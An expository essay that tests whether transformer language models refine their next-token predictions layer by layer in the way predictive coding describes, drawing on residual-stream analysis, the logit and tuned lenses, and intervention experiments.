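# Iterative Prediction and Refinement in Transformer Language Models

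## Predictive coding, transformers and what would count as refinement

Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive and act by predicting their input and reducing the errors in those predictions. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make predictions. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next.

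In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) call training language models on next-word prediction "a form of predictive coding", after the best-known algorithm in this branch of neuroscience. They also argue that transformers lack much that models of the brain have, chiefly actions, a compositional hierarchy and a memory for episodes. Knowing that a network predicts the next word doesn't tell us whether, between receiving the text and outputting the probabilities, it forms a guess, registers how wrong the guess is and corrects it several times, as the theory of predictive coding says brains do.

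### A training objective is not an algorithm

Next-word prediction is a training objective. During training, a program compares the network's output with the word that followed in the text, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this word would have received a higher probability. The objective defines what counts as a good output, but doesn't specify the steps by which the trained network produces it.

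The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point with evolution. Natural selection shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum. The essay uses this against the claim that language models are "just" next-word predictors. But if a system's inner workings can't be inferred from its objective, then a shared objective is also poor evidence that language models and the brain use the same methods.

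*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, shows how much a model's internal computation can differ from its training objective. It examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. A line break is one of the symbols the model can output, so predicting one is ordinary next-word prediction. But the paper reports a mechanism that nobody could have inferred from that objective. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curved surface in its internal activity, accumulates word lengths along it, and uses later steps to twist the curves.

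A complete description of a task doesn't determine the method used to do it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that had learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Others, with a different width or strength of attention, use a qualitatively different procedure, and often run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that, described more coarsely, both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a classical way to recover a number from its remainders). So whether two systems "do the same thing" depends on how finely one describes them. Comparing transformers with the brain theory therefore requires an exact version of the theory, because a loose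 one, such as "it improves a guess", would fit nearly any computation that ends in a good answer.

### The predictive coding algorithm

The term "predictive coding" has a narrow and a broad sense. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, notes that some writers reserve it for the network that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, while others find that too narrow. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing it with transformers, because we can check it part by part. Their network has two kinds of unit: representation units, which hold the current estimate and make predictions, and error units, which compute how far off those predictions are.

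Rao and Ballard arranged such units in levels and trained the network on patches of natural photographs. Each higher level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below, and the lower level sends back only the part the prediction missed. Both levels adjust, and the cycle repeats on the same image.

Rao and Ballard wanted to explain endstopping in the visual cortex, where some neurons respond strongly to a short bar but little or not at all when the bar extends beyond the small patch of the visual field they cover. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, describes their explanation. In natural scenes, a short edge is usually part of a longer one. A higher level covers a wider region, so it predicts the middle of a long bar well, and the error units have little left to signal. A short bar doesn't match the prediction, so the error units fire. In the 1999 simulation,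 28 of the 32 error units at the first level showed endstopping, and 23 of those 28 lost it when Rao and Ballard switched off the downward connections.

Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, gave the scheme a statistical basis and argued that the downward connections are necessary. Perception has to work back from sensations to their causes. Upward connections alone can do this when the process that produced the sensations is reversible and the causes are independent of one another. The process isn't reversible when one object hides part of another, because the hidden part can't be recovered from the image. The brain then needs a model that predicts sensations from their causes, which Friston assigns to the downward connections.

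The mathematics is short. In the notation of Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, x(l) is the list of activities at level l, and x(0) is the input. Level l+1 predicts level l through a matrix of weights W(l), and the prediction error is the difference between the two:

ε(l) = x(l) − W(l) x(l+1)

(Stenlund also passes each prediction through a nonlinear function, left out here.) The network as a whole has an energy, half the sum of all the squared errors:

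E = ½ ( |ε(0)|² + |ε(1)|² + … )

To perceive something, the network holds the input and the weights still and moves its activities downhill on E. For each level above the input, that gives the state update, where η is a small step size and the raised T marks the transposed matrix:

x(l) ← x(l) + η [ W(l−1)ᵀ ε(l−1) − ε(l) ]

The bracket contains two terms. The error from the level below moves the estimate towards a value that would have predicted that level better, and the estimate's own error moves it back towards the value that the level above predicts.

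In a one-variable example of predictive coding, the observation is 4, the network predicts it as 2s, and the estimate s starts at 1. The energy is ½(4 − 2s)², so with a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1 × 2 × (4 − 2s) to s.

| Step | Estimate s | Prediction 2s | Error 4 − 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.784 | 3.568 | 0.432 |

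Each error is 0.6 times the previous one, so after ten steps the error is about 0.01 and s is close to 2. Convergence depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the same rule makes the error alternate between 2 and −2 forever, and with a larger step size the error grows.

If a level above expects s to be 1, and its error has equal weight, the estimate settles at 1.8. The error is then 0.4 against the observation and 0.8 against the expectation, and the two forces cancel (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The algorithm combines evidence with prior belief in this way, so a settled network may still have errors.

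The network also learns from those leftover errors. Once the activities have settled, it changes its weights slightly, in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity that made the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight of 2 in the example would rise by 0.01 × 0.4 × 1.8, to 2.0072. The same errors drive both the settling of the activities and the change in the weights, which Stenlund sums up as "fast inference, slow learning".

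None of this shows that brains work this way. *The phantastic organ*, a sympathetic review, says the cells that are supposed to send errors upward are speculative. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) report that in single-neuron recordings, genuine prediction errors seem to emerge in the prefrontal cortex, not in the sensory areas where the theory puts them. The algorithm is still well defined, so transformers can be compared with it whether or not the cortex runs it.

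### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. Modern language models keep its main parts. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000 entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. The original transformer had stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96 layers.

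Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Here d is the length of the keys, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A mask blocks each position from using later ones, so the model can't use the token it has to predict. Each layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. The second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by another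 matrix.

Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. Treating the two as one step, and writing h(l) for the vector after layer l:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

F stands for everything the layer computes, including what attention brings in from earlier positions, and F(h(l)) is called the layer contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If only three tokens existed and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers.

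The residual update resembles the worked example, where s became s + 0.2 × error, because both add a correction to a running value. This likeness helps explain why some researchers favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer makes a small update that improves one running prediction. But the additive form is very weak evidence for the hypothesis. Any change from an old vector to a new one can be written as the old vector plus a difference, so what matters is how the layer computes that difference.

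Elhage and colleagues instead describe the residual stream as a communication channel. In a large model it has thousands of dimensions, and a layer can store a result in some of them for a particular later layer to read, without changing the rest. On this view, many of the layers' contributions are intermediate results, and the vector halfway through the model need not contain a rough version of the answer.

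Researchers use a few standard measurements to tell these possibilities apart. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Elhage and colleagues used it to find MLP neurons whose output points nearly opposite to their input, which suggests that those neurons delete information from the stream. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It sums p × log(p/q) over all the tokens. The result is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p.

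Ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes, is the only one of the three that tests whether the network uses something it contains. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives a clear example from a small model trained on the line-break task. Deleting the part of the model's activity that holds the character count has no effect early in training, but it damages the predictions more and more as the counting curve forms.

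### Five tests

The parts of predictive coding translate into five tests that one can put to a transformer.

1. There is a running prediction, and later computation uses it.
2. Some signal in the network represents the error of that prediction.
3. The updates depend on that error, and they reduce it.
4. The same operation repeats, and the repetitions approach a stable result.
5. Higher levels send predictions back to lower levels.

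A network that met the first three criteria but not the last two would still be refining a prediction, though not by predictive coding.

For an ordinary transformer in a single forward pass, the design alone decides the last two. The fourth fails because the layers don't share weights. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the MLPs "use different parameters from layer to layer", so each layer applies a function of its own, where the predictive coding network applies one rule at every step. Training could still push neighbouring layers towards similar functions, and one can look for that. Nothing in the architecture requires it, though, and nothing makes the stack wait for a stable result. It stops after its last layer, settled or not. (Looped models, which apply one block of layers several times, are built differently and need separate treatment.)

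Information in a forward pass also travels only upward, so the transformer fails the fifth test. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, treated this as a defect because a layer can use what lower layers have computed, at its own position and at earlier ones, but never the more abstract results from higher layers. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, explain why designers can't simply connect a token's upper layers to its own lower layers. Each would have to wait for the other. Running the layers several times for the same token avoids this problem, and a predictive coding network does that. The fourth and fifth failures therefore have the same cause, which is that the transformer goes through its layers only once per token and so has no later pass in which lower layers could receive feedback.

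Because transformers have no path from later layers back to earlier ones, they can fail questions that take two steps, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person. The model sometimes completes the first step too late to have layers left for the second. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

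Tang and Lu added a downward path to existing models by connecting the upper layers at one token to the lower layers at the next, which avoids the circularity. They tested it on parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits has an odd number of 1s. A fine-tuned Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 53.78% right, barely better than chance, and reached 100% with the downward connections. However, a downward path meets only part of the fifth test. The connections carry whatever signal proved useful in training, and no unit subtracts that signal from the activity below to obtain an error.

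The first three tests need experiments, and each is easy to get wrong. For the first, a researcher may be able to read a sensible guess at the next token from a middle layer, but the guess may be a by-product that no later layer uses, so the test needs an intervention as well as a readout. For the second, an error signal has to track the gap between a prediction and the thing predicted. A signal that rises whenever the model is uncertain isn't enough, because a model can be rightly uncertain, as it should be about a fair coin.

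Loose comparisons probably omit the third test most often. Improvement in predictions from layer to layer isn't enough to pass it, because a layer can improve the prediction by retrieving a fact and adding it to the stream, without using any error signal. In the worked example, doubling the error doubles the correction. An experimenter could check for that dependence directly by altering the supposed error signal and observing whether the next update changes to match.

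### Layers, tokens and training

The difficulty with the second test is deciding what the error is measured against. In the visual cortex model, the input is there from the start, and the network can compare its prediction with it at every step. A transformer, however, predicts a token that hasn't arrived yet, so what its error is measured against depends on which of three timescales one has in mind.

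| Timescale | What changes | What stays fixed | The token that actually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across layers | The residual stream | The text and the weights | Absent |
| Across tokens | The text | The weights | Arrives one position later |
| Across training | The weights | The architecture | Known to the training program |

Within one forward pass, the mask hides the true next token from every layer, so no layer can compute the error of the next-token prediction. Any error signals between layers must concern something else, such as a mismatch between what the residual stream currently encodes and what attention brings in from earlier text. Such signals are possible, but they would not show that the model corrects its prediction against the actual next token.

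When a model reads a document, the token it was predicting at one position becomes the input at the next. Attention at that next position can also reach the previous position's activations, so the upper layers have access to both the earlier prediction and the actual token. The architecture therefore allows a model to compare the two, but experiments are needed to determine whether any trained model does.

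In autoregressive generation, the model picks a token from its own probabilities, and that token becomes the next input. The input therefore doesn't provide independent information about the world. The token is also the only thing passed from the top layer back to the bottom, so the alternatives the model considered and their probabilities are not passed back. Tirosh and colleagues put the token's capacity at about 17 bits, enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of 100,000. By comparison, a vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 8,192 bits.

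Their own architecture feeds the model's probabilities for the 1,024 most likely candidates back to the bottom of the stack along with each token, so the returning signal is literally a prediction. They tested it on tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. An ordinary two-layer transformer of the same depth did no better than chance on sequences of 12 or more steps, even with eight times the training. The version with feedback, trained on the states of a recurrent network, solved every length up to the 16 steps it had trained on and was still 96% accurate at 32.

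Training uses an explicit prediction error. Suppose the three tokens have predicted probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second one actually follows. Subtracting these from the observed values (0, 1, 0) gives −0.67, 0.76 and −0.09. With the usual training objective, this is exactly the signal that adjusts the final scores. An algorithm called backpropagation then carries it down through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Training therefore has an error, updates that depend on it and a downward path, and to that extent the claim that language models learn by a form of predictive coding is sound.

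The likeness is limited even there. Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, point out that backpropagation needs a separate backward phase after the forward pass, whereas predictive coding keeps its errors inside the network and uses them to revise the activities before changing the weights. The two can still perform almost equally well, so performance is weak evidence of which one was used. On a corpus of Wikipedia text, a network trained with their version of predictive coding needed 1.865 bits per character on unseen passages, and one trained with backpropagation needed 1.864.

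In another experiment, they trained a network to track the position of a very small drone. After training, with the weights fixed, the network received occasional observations of the drone's state and corrected its running estimate using the same error-reducing procedure as in training. Its error in the final position fell from 0.805 metres to 0.402. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, the training program computes the prediction error and uses it to adjust the weights, and that program doesn't run when the finished model answers a question. Any correction at that stage has to come from operations the model learned in training.

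## Reading the predicted token at each layer

If the layers of a transformer refine a running prediction, that prediction should exist in some form at intermediate layers. To look for it, researchers take the residual stream after an intermediate layer, such as layer 20 of 48, convert it into next-token probabilities as though it were the final vector, and see which token is most probable. Doing this at every layer gives a sequence of predictions that usually improves with depth. This is the most direct evidence for iterative inference, but it is easy to overinterpret because the conversion itself can produce part of the prediction it appears to reveal.

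### Layers as refinements

The idea predates the transformer and comes from image classifiers called residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running vector, much as a transformer layer does. ResNets lost little accuracy when researchers removed a layer, and many reorderings of their layers did only slight damage. Under the usual account of deep networks, each layer builds more abstract features out of the ones below it, so removing a layer should ruin everything above it. This did happen in an ordinary 15-layer network, where removing any one layer raised the error on a ten-class image task to about 90%, no better than chance.

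To explain this, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a group of neighbouring layers all estimate the same features. The first layer in the group gives a rough estimate and the rest improve it. If a(k) is the value of a feature after layer k, and A is the value it is converging to, then the mean of a(k) − A over many images should be zero. This means that a single estimate may be far off, but the estimates can't be consistently too high or too low. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. In three of the network's four groups of layers, the mean error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. The last group underestimated its final values.

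*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) concluded that lower blocks in ResNets mostly build new representations and higher blocks mostly refine them. In some of the ResNets studied, the first few blocks made large changes, up to twice the length of the vector they received, and removing the first block was catastrophic. The higher blocks made small changes. Many of the images whose predictions they corrected were borderline cases, where a shift of less than 10% in probability was enough to change the answer.

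### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blog post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), brought the idea to language models with a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's own final step to a vector from the middle:

LogitLens(h) = softmax( W · Norm(h) )

W is the model's output matrix, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. Because the residual stream is a sum, using the logit lens amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

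nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version has 48 layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came words of the right type, and then better guesses. When the text broke off in the middle of a word, at "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading completed it as "autoreceptor" before later layers reached the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", an early reading was "million". The later layers moved to a comma, and the right answer was "billion".

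In the post, nostalgebraist also measured the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the final output, and found that it shrank smoothly. Part of that decrease is guaranteed, because the last reading is the output and so the divergence must end at zero. The smoothness is more informative, but nostalgebraist gives an ordinary explanation for it. A residual layer leaves its input in place unless it learns to do otherwise, and training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. A network that met both conditions would change its vector gradually whether or not it was correcting errors.

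The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. If each layer rotated the vector and the next layer accounted for the rotation, the model would compute the same output, but the lens would return gibberish. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens fails on several models. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

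They also found a bias. Averaged over a large body of text, a lens ought to give each token the same probability as the model's final output does. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens missed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the same measure puts a Pythia model with 160 million parameters only 0.0068 bits away from one with 12 billion. (Pythia is a family of openly published models that researchers often use for this kind of work.)

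Belrose and colleagues take the bias seriously because a rational person can't expect their opinion to drift in a known direction. If you know that tomorrow's forecast will, on average, put the chance of rain at 80%, you should put it at 80% today. Similarly, a gambler who knew that the logit lens assigns too little probability to certain tokens at layer 10 could profit indefinitely by betting on them. So one can't treat the lens's readings as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in, either because the middle layers hold no such belief or because the lens decodes it incorrectly.

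Belrose and colleagues assumed a misreading and repaired the lens. Their tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l):

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A(l) h(l) + b(l) )

With the model's own weights frozen, a training program chooses A(l) and b(l) to make this quantity as small as possible on average over a body of text:

KL( p ‖ TunedLens(h(l)) )

Here p is the model's final output for the same text. The lens is trained to match this output rather than the token that actually follows, which keeps it from learning facts about language that the model doesn't know. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the predictor is choosing between. Its perplexity fell in later layers.

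*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often the top token at each layer of a 12-layer model was the correct next token, measured over 204,800 tokens.

| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors, before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 (output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

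The averages rise at every step, but some individual predictions get worse. Under the tuned lens, the correct token never ranked first for 53% of the tokens in the text, and it ranked first at the end for 39%. For the remaining 8%, about one token in twelve, it ranked first at some layer but a later layer displaced it.

### Why training makes layers reduce the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues had a mathematical argument for expecting refinement in any residual network, and Belrose and colleagues carried it over to transformers. Write L(h) for the loss the model would have if its output matrix read the vector h directly. The gradient g(l) lists how steeply that loss rises in each direction from h(l). If the layer contribution F(h(l)) is small, the loss changes by roughly that contribution multiplied by the slope:

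L(h(l+1)) ≈ L(h(l)) + F(h(l)) · g(l)

Applying this to every layer in turn gives the loss at the top of the stack:

L(final) ≈ L(h(0)) + Σ F(h(l)) · g(l)

Training lowers the left-hand side. The layers can't affect L(h(0)), so the products on the right have to fall. A product is negative when the layer's contribution points against the gradient, and moving in that direction lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes layer contributions towards the negative gradient. An algorithm designed to reduce the error step by step would move in the same direction.

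The argument has two gaps. First, it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the contribution, so it is unreliable for layers that change the stream a lot. Second, only the sum has to fall, so a layer could raise L by storing an intermediate result that a later layer uses to lower L by more.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in ResNets and found a negative cosine similarity between contribution and gradient in every block, more strongly negative in the higher ones. Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model, using about 16 million tokens of text. In every layer the similarity was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. They compared it with the similarity between random vectors of the same length, 8,388,608 entries (4,096 for each of 2,048 positions). Only 5% of the random pairs had a similarity below −0.0006,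 because random directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

The alignment is clearly not due to chance, but it is small. A similarity of −0.05 means that one twentieth of the contribution's length, or 0.25% of its squared length, lies along the gradient. Nearly everything a layer adds points in directions that don't change the loss to a first approximation. This fits the view of the residual stream as a communication channel full of intermediate results at least as well as the view of it as a vector that each layer moves slightly towards the answer.

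The negative sign is also weak evidence. To first order, the product of contribution and gradient is the layer's effect on the loss, so a negative product means only that the layer lowers the loss. Most layers of a trained network should do this on average, including those that only retrieve facts.

The gradient also depends on the true next token, which isn't available to any layer. But a layer can have evidence about how likely each token is. In the earlier three-token example, the predicted probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose that after similar texts the tokens actually follow 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Averaged over many such texts, the predicted values minus the observed ones are then 0.17, −0.16 and −0.01. A layer that uses evidence from the context to shift the probabilities towards the true odds will move them in the opposite direction to this average error, without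 computing the error. The third test requires updates that depend on an error signal, and this measurement can't detect such a dependence.

### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues give the fullest account of what the readings contain in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (released October 2025, revised March 2026). They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and summarised the results as "Guess-then-Refine".

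The researchers first examined word frequency. Using English Wikipedia, they sorted each model's vocabulary into the ten most common tokens (23–25% of the text), the next 90 (16–20%), the next 900 (16–21%) and the rest (35–40%). Then they gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer, but about a third in the final output. The other models showed a similar trend.

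About 80% of the first-layer guesses from the ten most common tokens differed from the final prediction, as did nearly 100% of guesses outside the hundred most common. Gupta and colleagues call these changes refinement, but their measure counts every change of the top token, so it doesn't distinguish improving a guess from discarding it. Changing "big" to "enormous" is refinement in the ordinary sense, while changing "the" to "Paris" probably isn't.

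The part-of-speech study ran the models on 100,000 passages for each word class and recorded the layer at which the final prediction first became the top token. For determiners such as "the", this happened around layer 5 in both Pythia and Llama 3. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it happened closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final one when the final one was a function word or punctuation mark. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that easier predictions need fewer layers. But function words are also the most common words. If "the" is usually the top token at early layers, whatever the passage, then passages whose final prediction is "the" will seem to have settled early even when the match is a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they recorded the layer after which the prediction stayed on top, but a default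 guess that happened to match the final prediction would pass that check too.

The factual recall test used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", with answers of one to three tokens. When the models answered correctly, a one-token answer first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both, but later tokens came sooner. In three-token answers, Pythia's average was layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. When the models answered incorrectly, the first token of a longer answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer, although later tokens still tended to come sooner. Token frequency can't easily explain the differences within correct answers, because names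 of places and people are not among the most common tokens.

The multiple-choice study is the strongest part of the paper because it includes an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. The models answered exam questions with options A to D, judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and did two other tasks with a fixed set of answers, after seeing four examples each time. The permitted answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model moved between them in the second half. On the sentiment task, Pythia's readings favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

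To check this, Gupta and colleagues gave the model a sentiment question and took the activation vector at the position just before the answer. They then inserted it at the same layer and position while the model worked on an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, the tuned lens had given about the right depth for this switch. In Llama 3 its estimate was too deep, because near-misses such as "neutral", which was not an option, or a lower-case letter kept the valid options from all reaching the top ranks.

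This shows that the later layers use what the stream holds at that position, as the first test requires. But replacing the early vector with one from an unrelated task made little difference to the kind of answer the model gave, so the later layers evidently rebuilt what they needed from the rest of the text through attention. This is evidence against the early guess being a first draft that those layers correct, since replacing the draft should then have had a larger effect. The experiment leaves some doubt, because it counted only whether the answer was a letter or a sentiment word, and two prompts that both stop just before an answer may already have similar vectors there.

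Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, compared the readings with the correct answer instead of the model's own output. They had GPT-2 XL predict the last word of 330 English idioms and used the logit lens to track the loss on the correct word through all 48 layers. The median loss fell at almost every layer, even for idioms the model got wrong. For those it got right, most of the drop occurred in layers 20 to 38.

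Their layer-by-layer readings help check what this falling loss consists of. For "every cloud has a silver", the top token went through "coin", "ware" and "medal", stayed on "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22, and then became "lining". For "pie in the", it was "midst" for most of layers 10 to 22, then "pudding", "mouth" and "pie", and finally "sky" at layer 38. Once the model identified the idiom, the word that completes it replaced words associated with the most recent token or the topic. The probability of the right word may well have been rising before then, as the loss figures suggest, but earlier top tokens such as "fish", which makes "silverfish", were not rough versions of the final answer.

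Brothers and colleagues also looked for a sign of uncertainty. They measured the final-layer loss on the token the model chose, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for incorrect ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect completion, it was higher for the incorrect one 92% of the time. This makes it a useful warning signal, but the researchers computed it from outside the model, using only the output, and their results don't show any layer using such a quantity. They also point out that it misses confident mistakes and can't distinguish an open-ended prompt from a lack of knowledge. It is a signal of uncertainty, not the signal of error that the second test requires.

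### Does the early guess belong to the lens?

The common words in early layers have a less interesting explanation, which is that a tuned lens predicts common tokens when the stream contains nothing useful about the text. With no such information, the lens would have to return the same probabilities q for every passage. Training would minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final outputs and q, which makes q the average of those outputs. If "the" has the highest average probability, at perhaps 5%, the lens will rank "the" first for every passage. All of its top guesses will then be among the ten most common tokens, even though the model's final top guesses are among those ten only a third of the time.

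So a layer that held little information and made no guess would show an excess of common words. Gupta and colleagues use nearly the same reasoning to support their own view. They argue that without context, the best strategy is to bet on the most common tokens. But it is unclear whether the model follows that strategy or only the lens does. The *Tuned Lens* documentation describes the readings as "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations", but the model may not have made that prediction itself.

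Gupta and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared the average probability of each token under the tuned lens with its average in the final output and found that the two match, so the lens doesn't inflate common words. But the averages would also match under the empty-layer explanation. They also argue that a flaw in the lens would affect every layer, since each layer's lens has the same training objective, whereas common words dominate only the early layers. This argument works against a constant bias, but not against a default to common words that fades as the layers fill with information.

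Their third reply is better because it changes the lens itself. They retrained it on Pythia 6.9B after cutting the influence of the word "the" on the training objective by a factor of 1,000, to match that of a much less common token. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. If the lens had only been reproducing the word's frequency in training, "the" should have nearly vanished. This suggests that the early stream does lean towards "the". The result isn't conclusive, since they adjusted only one word and the lens has no separate control for each token. It adjusts a vector of 4,096 numbers from which the output matrix computes some 50,000 scores, so raising the scores of other common words may also raise the score of "the".

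The accuracy figures in *Darkness Visible* also suggest that there is some information about the next token after the first layer, though not much. Before any layer has run, the tuned lens is right 3.5% of the time. Always answering "the" would do about as well, judging by Gupta and colleagues' estimate that the word makes up 4–5% of Wikipedia. After one layer, the lens is right 9% of the time. The rest of the reading at that point is probably the lens's default.

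Using the untrained logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with early layers mostly predicting tokens outside the thousand most common. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure to decode those layers. That explanation is reasonable given the lens's bias, but the claim that early layers guess common words then depends on the trained lens.

An untrained lens can also favour some tokens by default. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test in which an adapter fed pictures into a language model and the experimenters checked which animal word ranked higher at each part of the image. In pictures that contained cats and no dogs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cats until about layer 45. Someone who looked only at pictures of dogs would have concluded that the model recognised them from early on.

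### One lens for all layers

A deeper objection, which would apply even if every layer were full of information, is that fitting a new lens to each layer will show improving predictions in almost any deep network. Suppose an image classifier first computes edges, then curves, then eyes, and then faces. Edges are weak evidence that the picture shows a person, eyes are stronger evidence, and faces are nearly conclusive. Lenses trained at each stage would get steadily better at predicting "person" because the features become more informative, even though no stage before the last contained a guess.

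The same pattern appears in recurrent language models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, which keep the residual stream but process earlier text without attention. Perplexity again fell steadily with depth, so the pattern isn't specific to attention. In the Mamba models, which use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, the earliest readings returned the input token.

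If a model keeps its running prediction in one consistent format, one lens should work at every layer. Belrose and colleagues tested something close to this on Pythia 12B by training a lens on one layer and using it on another. The extra loss was usually small for neighbouring layers and grew with distance. A few dimensions with extremely large values appear early in the model, and moving a lens from a layer after that point to one before it added more loss than moving a lens the other way.

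Losses are small between neighbouring layers and grow as the layers get further apart. The first result can be cited for iterative inference and the second against it, but I would not treat either as strong evidence.

Each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so vectors from neighbouring layers are similar whatever they contain, and a lens fitted to one layer tends to work on the next. The model could still be refining a prediction even if its format changes across layers, because later layers can learn to read the format that earlier ones produce.

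Interventions are more informative. In Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues searched the residual stream for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output, then erased each one by setting it to its average value and ran the remaining layers. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also had a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. The tuned lens therefore uses information that the later layers depend on. That information could still be evidence for a prediction, such as the topic or language of the text, rather than a prediction the model has already formed.

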